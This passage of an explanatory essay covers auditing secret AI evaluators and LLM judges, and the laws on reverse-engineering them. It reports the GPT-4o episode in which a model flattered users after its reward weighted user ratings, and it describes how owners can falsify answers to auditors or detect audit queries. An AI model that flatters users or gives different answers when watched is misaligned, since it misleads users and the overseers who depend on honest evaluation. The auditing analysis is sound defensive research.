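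This can happen even if the main reward model stays the same. Suppose the model scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the main reward counts for 80 percent of the total and ratings for 20 percent, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

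Inverse reinforcement learning might have shown that the update rewarded flattery, since outsiders could use the previous GPT-4o as the "before" version. But it would have recovered only the combined reward, which would not point to the thumbs-up button. Willison had also suspected ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

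The theory about the system prompt was easier to test. Developers could have run an older version of GPT-4o with and without the phrase in its prompt and compared the answers. If the model didn't flatter users in either case, the phrase alone couldn't be the cause.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the explanation leaves out which other training techniques OpenAI used and whether it had also changed the system prompt.

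### Evaluators that change without notice

Anyone using ChatGPT as a judge that week would have had the old model on Wednesday and the flattering one on Saturday. By Monday OpenAI had given the flattering model new instructions, and by the following Wednesday it had restored an earlier model. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

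Developers can often avoid silent updates by requesting a fixed, dated version of a model. This doesn't help if a judge's owner revises the rubric. Providers also eventually retire old versions.

An auditor can detect many such changes by resending a fixed set of inputs, called control queries, at intervals. Suppose an auditor sends 200 control pairs twice on the first day, and the judge changes its verdict on 5 percent of them by chance. If the judge is still the same a week later, about 10 verdicts should differ from the first set, and 16 or more will differ only about 4 percent of the time. If an update raised the share of changed verdicts to 10 percent, 16 or more would differ about 85 percent of the time.

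Comparisons between answers of similar quality make the best controls, because a small change in the judge won't affect a comparison between an excellent answer and a terrible one. The controls also have to cover the attribute that changes. OpenAI's tests before the April update generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a release specifically measured flattery. A control set of maths solutions could have missed the change too.

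Controls can't show why a judge changed, because a new rubric and a new language model might alter the same 20 verdicts. If an audit takes several days, the auditor should also test attributes in random order. If the auditor tests headings on Thursday and citations on Saturday, an update on Friday could look like a difference between headings and citations.

The auditor should therefore report the date of the reconstruction, the evaluator's version, the settings and the results of the controls, and keep every input and output. Once the owner retires a version, nobody can query it, so these records are the only way to check the claims.

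Owners can also stop providing some kinds of output. If a judge no longer returns token probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by repeating a query and counting the answers. It takes about 860 repeats to estimate a 10 percent probability with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, whereas a single query used to return the exact number. Very rare answers may never appear.

### When the company knows it is being audited

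A change during an audit can also raise suspicions that the owner is trying to influence the result. Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a study of the platform's effect on political polarisation in 2020. Auditors can't tell from the outputs alone whether a change like this is routine or meant to affect the audit.

In other cases the purpose is clearer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation into Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that came up, which made scams look rarer than they were.

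Most of the theory about this problem concerns fairness audits of classifiers, programs that make yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor usually measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a bank approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the gap is 0.10.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what happens if the company changes its model after the audit. The auditor can send the old queries again, so the new model has to give the same answers to those. It can answer everything else differently. An audit is manipulation-proof if the estimated gap would still be accurate:

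$$\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)}|\mu(h)-\hat{\mu}|\le\epsilon$$

Here $h^*$ is the company's model during the audit, $S$ is the set of audit queries, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models the company might use. The set $\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)$ contains the models in $\mathcal{H}$ that give the same answer as $h^*$ to every audit query. The true gap for model $h$ is $\mu(h)$, the auditor's estimate is $\hat{\mu}$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error.

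An ordinary random sample can give an accurate estimate without meeting this condition. Suppose the auditor checks the model's answers for 100 of 200 women, chosen at random. If the model is flexible enough, the company can keep those 100 answers and change the other 100, which could move women's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

An ordinary estimate takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ queries. For a manipulation-proof one, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, give the figure for random sampling as on the order of

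$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of models in the class. A larger class needs more queries because it contains more models that could match the audited answers by luck. With a million possible models and an error of 0.05, the formula gives about 5,500 queries, compared with 400 for an ordinary estimate, ignoring constant factors in both.

If the company could use a model that gives any combination of answers to $N$ possible inputs, the class has $2^N$ members. The formula then gives about 277 queries per input, although one query per input would test them all. Yan and Zhang describe a better strategy that picks each query to rule out as many troublesome models as possible, but finding the best queries is computationally impractical. For fully flexible models, Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that no strategy beats random sampling, because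 the answer to one query gives no information about any other. They argue that regulators should have more than black-box access.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company could still change after an audit. If it can choose any answers outside the audit, it can increase the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, $B$ is the number of people the auditor checks, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 male applicants and 500 of 1,000 female applicants. It could widen the gap by approving any of the 400 men it refused or refusing any of the 500 women it approved, so $N$ is 900. If the auditor checks 300 of these people, the bank can still increase the gap by 0.6, from 0.10 to 0.70.

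This limit holds even if the auditor chooses the best possible people to check. But it assumes a bank that doesn't care about making bad loans, and manipulation was less severe with ordinary classifiers in the researchers' experiments.

### Two changed answers in 400

A company that recognises audit queries doesn't have to wait until the audit is over. It can change some of the answers it sends to the auditor and leave the real model alone. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues calculated that the number of answers it must change is at least

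$$(|d|-\epsilon)\times n_{\min}$$

rounded up to a whole number. Here $d$ is the true gap on the audit queries, $\epsilon$ is now the largest gap the auditor allows, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of queries about the smaller group. If the audit has 400 queries, half for each group, each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by 0.005. Changing two answers is therefore enough to hide an excess of 0.01, and changing 20 is enough to hide 0.10.

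Auditors can try to catch this by including control queries whose proper answers they already know, perhaps from crowdworkers or from the company's public service. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers and the audit includes $k$ controls, the chance that it changes at least one control is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the probability that the company can't tell a control from an ordinary audit query. For an audit with 400 queries, the formula gives these results:

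| Answers the company changes | 20 controls, none recognised | 20 controls, half recognised | 100 controls, none recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 99% |

Controls work well for catching large manipulations but poorly for small ones. To have a 95 percent chance of catching two changed answers, the auditor would need about 600 controls, which is more than the whole audit.

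### Hiding what the auditor knows and asks

An auditor can also compare the answers with those an honest company's system would probably give. For example, an auditor testing a social media moderation system might have a collection of posts that clearly break the rules or clearly don't. Too many wrong answers on these posts would suggest that the company had altered the answers to look fair.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, proved that this works only if the auditor keeps the collection secret. A company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Secrecy limits how much unfairness the company can hide, but the company can still hide some, because even honest systems make mistakes. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some wrong answers, and a few of those can be deliberate.

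Another defence is to keep the company from knowing which answers the auditor will read. In the system that Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2026, the company answers many more queries than the auditor needs. The auditor then reads some of the answers using private information retrieval, an encryption method that hides which ones were read.

Suppose the allowed gap between two groups' approval rates is 0.20, the true gap is 0.21, and the auditor reads a random 400 of 40,000 answers, half from each group. If both approval rates are near 50 percent, the gap in the sample will typically differ from the true gap by about 0.05. To be 95 percent sure of passing, the company would have to reduce the gap in the full set to about 0.12. It would need to change about 1,800 answers, or 4.5 percent of the full set, instead of two in 400, or 0.5 percent. The chance of detecting the changes with twenty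 unrecognised controls would then be 60 percent, compared with 10 percent before.

The company can also commit to its answers by sending a digest, a short code computed from the full set, before the auditor reads any of them. If it later changes an answer, the set will no longer match the digest. The digest doesn't show that the answers came from the model that customers use. More complex cryptographic proofs can establish facts about the model without revealing it, but they need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. Secure hardware is an alternative for auditors who trust its manufacturer.

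An auditor can check for special treatment without the company's cooperation by sending the same queries through an official audit channel and an ordinary customer account, if the terms of service allow it. Differences between the answers may reveal special treatment, unless the company also recognises the auditor's customer account. Real customers could also donate answers they have already received.

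### From loan decisions to LLM judges

The calculation of how many answers an owner would have to change to hide a preference also applies to LLM judges, with little adjustment. If a judge chooses answers with headings 55 percent of the time, those answers would typically win about 431 of the 783 pairs in an audit. If the owner reversed 13 of those 431 verdicts, the preference would no longer be statistically significant.

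Such changes would be harder to catch than in a loan audit because judges are partly random. If the judge changes its verdict at random on 5 percent of repeated pairs, an official channel and a customer account would disagree on about 39 of the 783 pairs, give or take 6, so 13 more disagreements would barely stand out.

Paired edits are also easy to recognise, because two long answers that differ only in their headings and arrive a few seconds apart look like a test. When the judge scores one answer at a time, the auditor can send the two versions on different days and mix them with ordinary answers. When the judge has to compare two answers, the auditor can't separate the versions this way if they are compared directly, but could ask it to compare each version with a third answer instead.

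The results about flexible models are a warning for audits of LLM judges. A language model can follow almost any grading rule, and an owner can change the rule by editing a prompt, so an audit can't guarantee how a judge will grade other answers later. The exact limits in those results don't apply to LLM judges, because they concern approval rates in two groups and assume an owner who will do anything to deceive. None of these papers documents an owner who altered an LLM judge's verdicts for auditors.

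Some owners may also resist audits because a detailed audit could help someone copy the evaluator. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way to measure unfairness in a classifier without reconstructing it. The method learns how the classifier treats members of different groups relative to one another, and many different classifiers would fit what it learns. An equivalent audit of a judge would measure the effect of headings but reveal little else about the rubric. One version also tolerates an owner who falsifies answers, as long as the probability of falsifying any given comparison stays below one half. An owner who always falsifies the comparisons that matter most would break that condition.

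## What does the law allow?

No statute in the United States or the European Union seems to deal specifically with reconstructing an AI evaluator's rules, so older laws have to cover it. Suppose a researcher opens a paid account with a company that sells an LLM judge for customer-service replies. The researcher sends 20,000 queries, which would cost about $700 at GPT-6 Astra's rates, and publishes an inferred rubric that includes a penalty for non-native phrasing. The company could accuse the researcher of hacking, breach of contract, stealing a trade secret, or breaking a digital lock.

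### Is it hacking?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also lets companies sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. For years, prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had exceeded authorised access.

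The Supreme Court rejected the broad version of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. In June 2021 the court ruled in his favour by six votes to three (Cooley, *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, 2021). It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in the Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). Under this test, a researcher with a valid account has authorised access to the AI judge.

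In a footnote, the court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or could be a contract term. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues from the rest of the opinion that clever drafting won't easily turn a contract term into a gate.

The researcher's legal position would get worse if the company closed the account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a firm had accessed Facebook without authorisation by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop. That ruling predates *Van Buren*, but a ban looks a lot like a closed gate under the *Van Buren* test. Opening a second account after a ban is therefore riskier than sending the original 20,000 queries.

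The case closest to an audit is *Sandvig v. Barr*, which Christian Sandvig and other academics brought in 2016, two years after his paper on audit designs appeared. The group planned to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination by giving them false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. They argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

In 2018 the court ruled that the CFAA didn't cover most of the plaintiffs' plans but did prohibit creating fake accounts, according to the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*. The ruling on fake accounts would be doubtful after *Van Buren*, but the court had already changed its mind by March 2020, when Judge John Bates ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the act. Two of his reasons, quoted in MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules*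 (2020), were that such terms don't give people adequate notice of what is criminal, and that treating violations as crimes would raise "considerable nondelegation issues", meaning that private companies would in effect be writing criminal law.

The judge then dismissed the case as moot, because the planned research was legal under the act. The ACLU of DC, which represented the researchers, points out that this was one judge's opinion. Other courts don't have to follow it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

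### Did the researcher break a contract?

Breach of contract is probably the company's easiest claim, because customers usually have to accept its terms to open an account. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 prohibited reverse engineering its models, extracting output automatically and using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms have barred customers from reverse engineering or duplicating its services, and from using them to train competing models. Google's terms for the Gemini API (the interface through which programs send queries) have contained similar bans. Companies revise these terms often, so researchers should save the version in force when they send their queries.

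It is unclear whether paired edits count as reverse engineering. Before buying a year's subscription, a customer might check whether a judge prefers headings, which is much the same as what an auditor does. Publishing a document called "the hidden rubric" is harder to describe as ordinary quality control. It also matters how the queries are sent. A ban on automatic extraction may cover a script that operates a chatbot's website, whereas an API is meant for queries from programs.

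Training a surrogate raises a separate problem, because a copy of a judge competes with the original. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 banned customers from using output to build competing models, but allowed them to build classifiers they didn't distribute. A surrogate that sorts replies into good and bad might have qualified if the researcher kept it private, but posting it online for other researchers would have broken the condition.

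A company that proves a breach of contract still has to show what it lost, which may be hard when the researcher has paid for every query. But contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the analytics company hiQ probably hadn't violated the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

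### Is the inferred rubric a trade secret?

Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An AI evaluator's rubric could easily qualify. The law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or deception, but reverse engineering does not count as improper. For example, someone can lawfully buy a soft drink and work out its recipe in a laboratory.

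Querying a service can still be unlawful. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants used automated queries to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that no single quote was a trade secret, and that the court recognised a person would have needed thousands of hours to collect them all. In 2020 the appeals court said taking so many quotes with a bot could be improper even though anyone could look one up. In 2024 it upheld a judgment against the defendants.

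The imagined audit uses about 2,000 times fewer queries, and its purpose is to infer a rule rather than copy a database for a rival website. But the researcher has also agreed to terms that may prohibit reverse engineering. Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in trade secrets, calls it an open question whether breaking such terms counts as improper means.

A lawsuit over a medical chatbot might have answered this question. In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used stolen medical credentials to gain access and then prompted the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. The claims included computer fraud, breach of contract and circumventing copyright protection, but lawyers found the trade secrets claim the most interesting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Pathway replied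 that prompting a system through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*.

No court decided who was right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after another company, Doximity, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing case against Doximity. A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement soon afterwards. In the remaining case, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the claims and accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition, according to the case listing in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

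Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts might treat such prompting either as a breach of an existing duty or as something closer to traditional reverse engineering.

The researcher has a better defence than Pathway had, because they used a real name and inferred the rubric from grades instead of asking the AI judge to print it. If the AI judge did print its rubric, publishing it word for word could also infringe copyright. A rubric written in the researcher's own words is safer, because copyright protects a document's wording but not its ideas.

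Suing would also be awkward for the company because it would have to identify the secret. That means showing the judge the real rubric, probably under seal, and explaining which parts the researcher got right. If the inferred item about non-native phrasing came from the underlying language model's training and isn't in the rubric, the company would have to claim as its secret a preference it didn't know about.

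### Did the researcher break a digital lock?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the government considers requests for exemptions. Researchers already had one for good-faith security testing, and in 2023 they asked for another for testing AI systems for bias and other problems. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, supported an exemption.

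The Copyright Office turned the request down in October 2024. Its reasons, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), are more helpful to researchers than the result. The Office found that the research probably didn't infringe copyright and that section 1201 wasn't what stood in its way. It considered three kinds of barrier:

- Accounts: a password is a real access control, but someone who logs in with valid credentials hasn't bypassed it, even if they break the terms of service. Most district courts that have considered the question agree. The Office applied the same reasoning to researchers who open new accounts after a ban.
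- Rate limits: these make a user wait and don't require a key. A program that slows down when it gets an error message is complying with the limit. On the limited evidence it had, the Office didn't think that switching between internet addresses was circumvention either.
- Safeguards in the model: countless prompts pass through them in the ordinary way. A cleverly worded prompt may defeat their purpose, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

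If the researcher's script pauses whenever it reaches the judge's hourly limit, section 1201 is unlikely to be a problem. The Office added that it wasn't approving any of this conduct, and courts are free to disagree with the Office. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security probably remains illegal.

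The Copyright Office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own services, which it has no power to change. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026. New exemptions would normally last from October 2027 to October 2030. If supporters of AI research ask for an exemption again, they will need evidence that section 1201 itself is stopping the research.

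### What changes in the European Union?

European law gives some researchers a right to data that has no close equivalent in US federal law. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give internal data to researchers vetted by a national regulator. The European Commission designates which services are very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A supplementary law, the 2025 delegated act, sets out the procedure, and applications opened in October 2025. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask the regulator to amend the request but must propose an alternative.

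Article 40 also requires these platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing such access. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public posts.

None of this helps the researcher with the 20,000 queries. A company that sells grading to other businesses is neither a platform nor a search engine, however many replies its judge grades. ChatGPT's status is less clear. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. But even if the Commission designated it as a search engine, researchers would have to show why a reward model used in training was relevant to the risks of search.

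The most promising target may be the unpublished prompts that X gives Grok for labelling posts. Here Grok is a language model used as a judge inside a designated platform, and a vetted researcher studying political bias, for example, could ask for its instructions. It isn't quite an AI evaluator in the usual sense, because it grades posts by people as well as machines.

For everyone else, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive is roughly similar to US law. Article 3 allows people to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a contract can restrict reverse engineering, so a company could rely on its terms of service, as in the United States. The directive also has exceptions for freedom of expression and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. These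 could protect the finding about non-native phrasing better than they protect a full copy of the rubric.

People scored by an algorithm have stronger rights than people who study it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had produced the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough because she had to be able to understand the explanation. An acceptable explanation might be how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is essentially a paired edit performed by the algorithm's owner.

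The scoring company can't refuse simply by calling the formula a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. If a company used an LLM judge to reject job applicants automatically, the applicants could demand this kind of explanation. Neither the researcher nor a developer whose chatbot got a low score could demand one, because the right belongs to people and covers decisions that significantly affect them.

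### Stopping an audit without a judgment

Most companies will never need to test these arguments, because they can close the account. Researchers testing how easily chatbots could be tricked left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiments because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Midjourney twice banned a researcher who had reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted characters. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Copyright Office cited both cases as evidence that account controls affect research, although it found no sign that section 1201 had deterred anyone.

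A ban can disrupt much more than one audit. Academics told the Office that people may avoid auditing because they need the same accounts for their other research. Someone who studies language models for a living can't easily do without access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Facebook used the same power against New York University's Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers had installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the political ads they saw. Facebook told the project to stop in October 2020, and the following August it disabled the researchers' accounts, cutting off their access. The company said it had to protect users' privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. After Facebook had disabled the accounts, a senior official at the commission said publicly that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

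A lawsuit can also put pressure on critics even if it fails. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping posts in breach of contract and blamed it for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The decision would help the imagined researcher if customers stopped using the AI judge after reading the inferred rubric, since X had also tried to recover losses caused by a publication. But the dismissal took eight months, and a doctoral student with a $700 budget might have withdrawn the paper after receiving the first legal letter.

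### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't be punished. Security researchers have several. Besides the copyright exemption, the US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 against prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA. Many companies also promise not to sue people who report vulnerabilities responsibly. These protections may not cover research showing that an AI judge gives lower scores to non-native phrasing, because that concerns fairness rather than security. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says it is unclear whether they cover AI research at all. HackerOne runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in wider protection.

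In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under the legal protection, AI companies would commit not to sue over good-faith research that follows the companies' rules for reporting problems. The technical protection covers researchers' accounts. Companies would either let an independent body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance or give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal.

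The second part matters because, as the Copyright Office noted when it quoted the proposal, a promise not to sue doesn't prevent a suspension. Approval in advance would also give companies a way to tell auditors from people who want to game the judge, since 20,000 paired edits from either look much the same. But it would make it easier for a company to give auditors special treatment, so approved auditors would still need to check some results against ordinary accounts.

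More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea, but adoption has been slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered legal protection to people who report security flaws, which is narrower than what Longpre and colleagues asked for. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have passed a law that protects such research in general. Governments that are acting are still mostly concerned with security. Latvia, for example, held a public consultation on a safe harbour for security researchers in August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

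### Should evaluators be secret at all?

Companies have serious reasons for keeping grading rules private, most commonly to prevent gaming. If a judge gives an extra point for headings and everyone finds out, everyone will add headings, and the judge's scores will become a worse measure of quality. Scale AI and MLCommons hide their test material for related reasons.

Disclosing a scoring rule does more harm when the attribute it rewards is easy to fake. SCHUFA persuaded Germany's highest civil court in 2014 that the weights in its credit scores were trade secrets, yet in 2026 it published the full formula for its new score. People who know that formula still can't change how long they have had a credit card, whereas adding headings to a reply takes a second. Correctness falls somewhere in between, because the simplest way to produce an answer that looks correct is to find the correct one.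 The objection to disclosure is therefore strongest for rules that reward superficial features, which are also the rules an owner should most want to change.

Secrecy also protects an evaluator better against some developers than others. Meta could learn what Chatbot Arena's voters liked by entering many versions of a model, while a small developer had to guess. Publishing what voters reward would have reduced Meta's advantage, but it would also have shown every other developer what to imitate, which might have made the leaderboard less useful for everyone.

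A second concern is that a competitor could use several hundred queries to imitate a judge that a company may have spent years improving. Chambers warns that treating prompt extraction as legal reverse engineering could discourage some companies from building such systems, though it might also lead them to strengthen their defences. This is a good argument against letting rivals sell surrogates, but a weaker one against audits, because a competitor can't build a judge from the finding that non-native phrasing lowers scores by 0.8 points on average. The researcher's 20,000 graded replies would be much more useful to a competitor, so there is a case for sharing them only with people who want to check the result.

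Facebook cited privacy as its reason for stopping the Ad Observatory. That can be a good reason when an audit collects information about real users, and the concern applies to projects such as OpenSCHUFA that collect personal data from volunteers. It hardly applies to a researcher who writes the test replies and submits them from one account.

Security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the company first and wait about 90 days before publishing, which gives it time to release a fix. The imagined researcher could do the same with the penalty for non-native phrasing. This works less well for a reward model, because a chatbot trained on its scores may keep the preference after the owner has repaired the grader. And if the company considers the preference a legitimate part of its rubric, it may not intend to fix it. The researcher would then have to decide whether to publish without the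 company's agreement.
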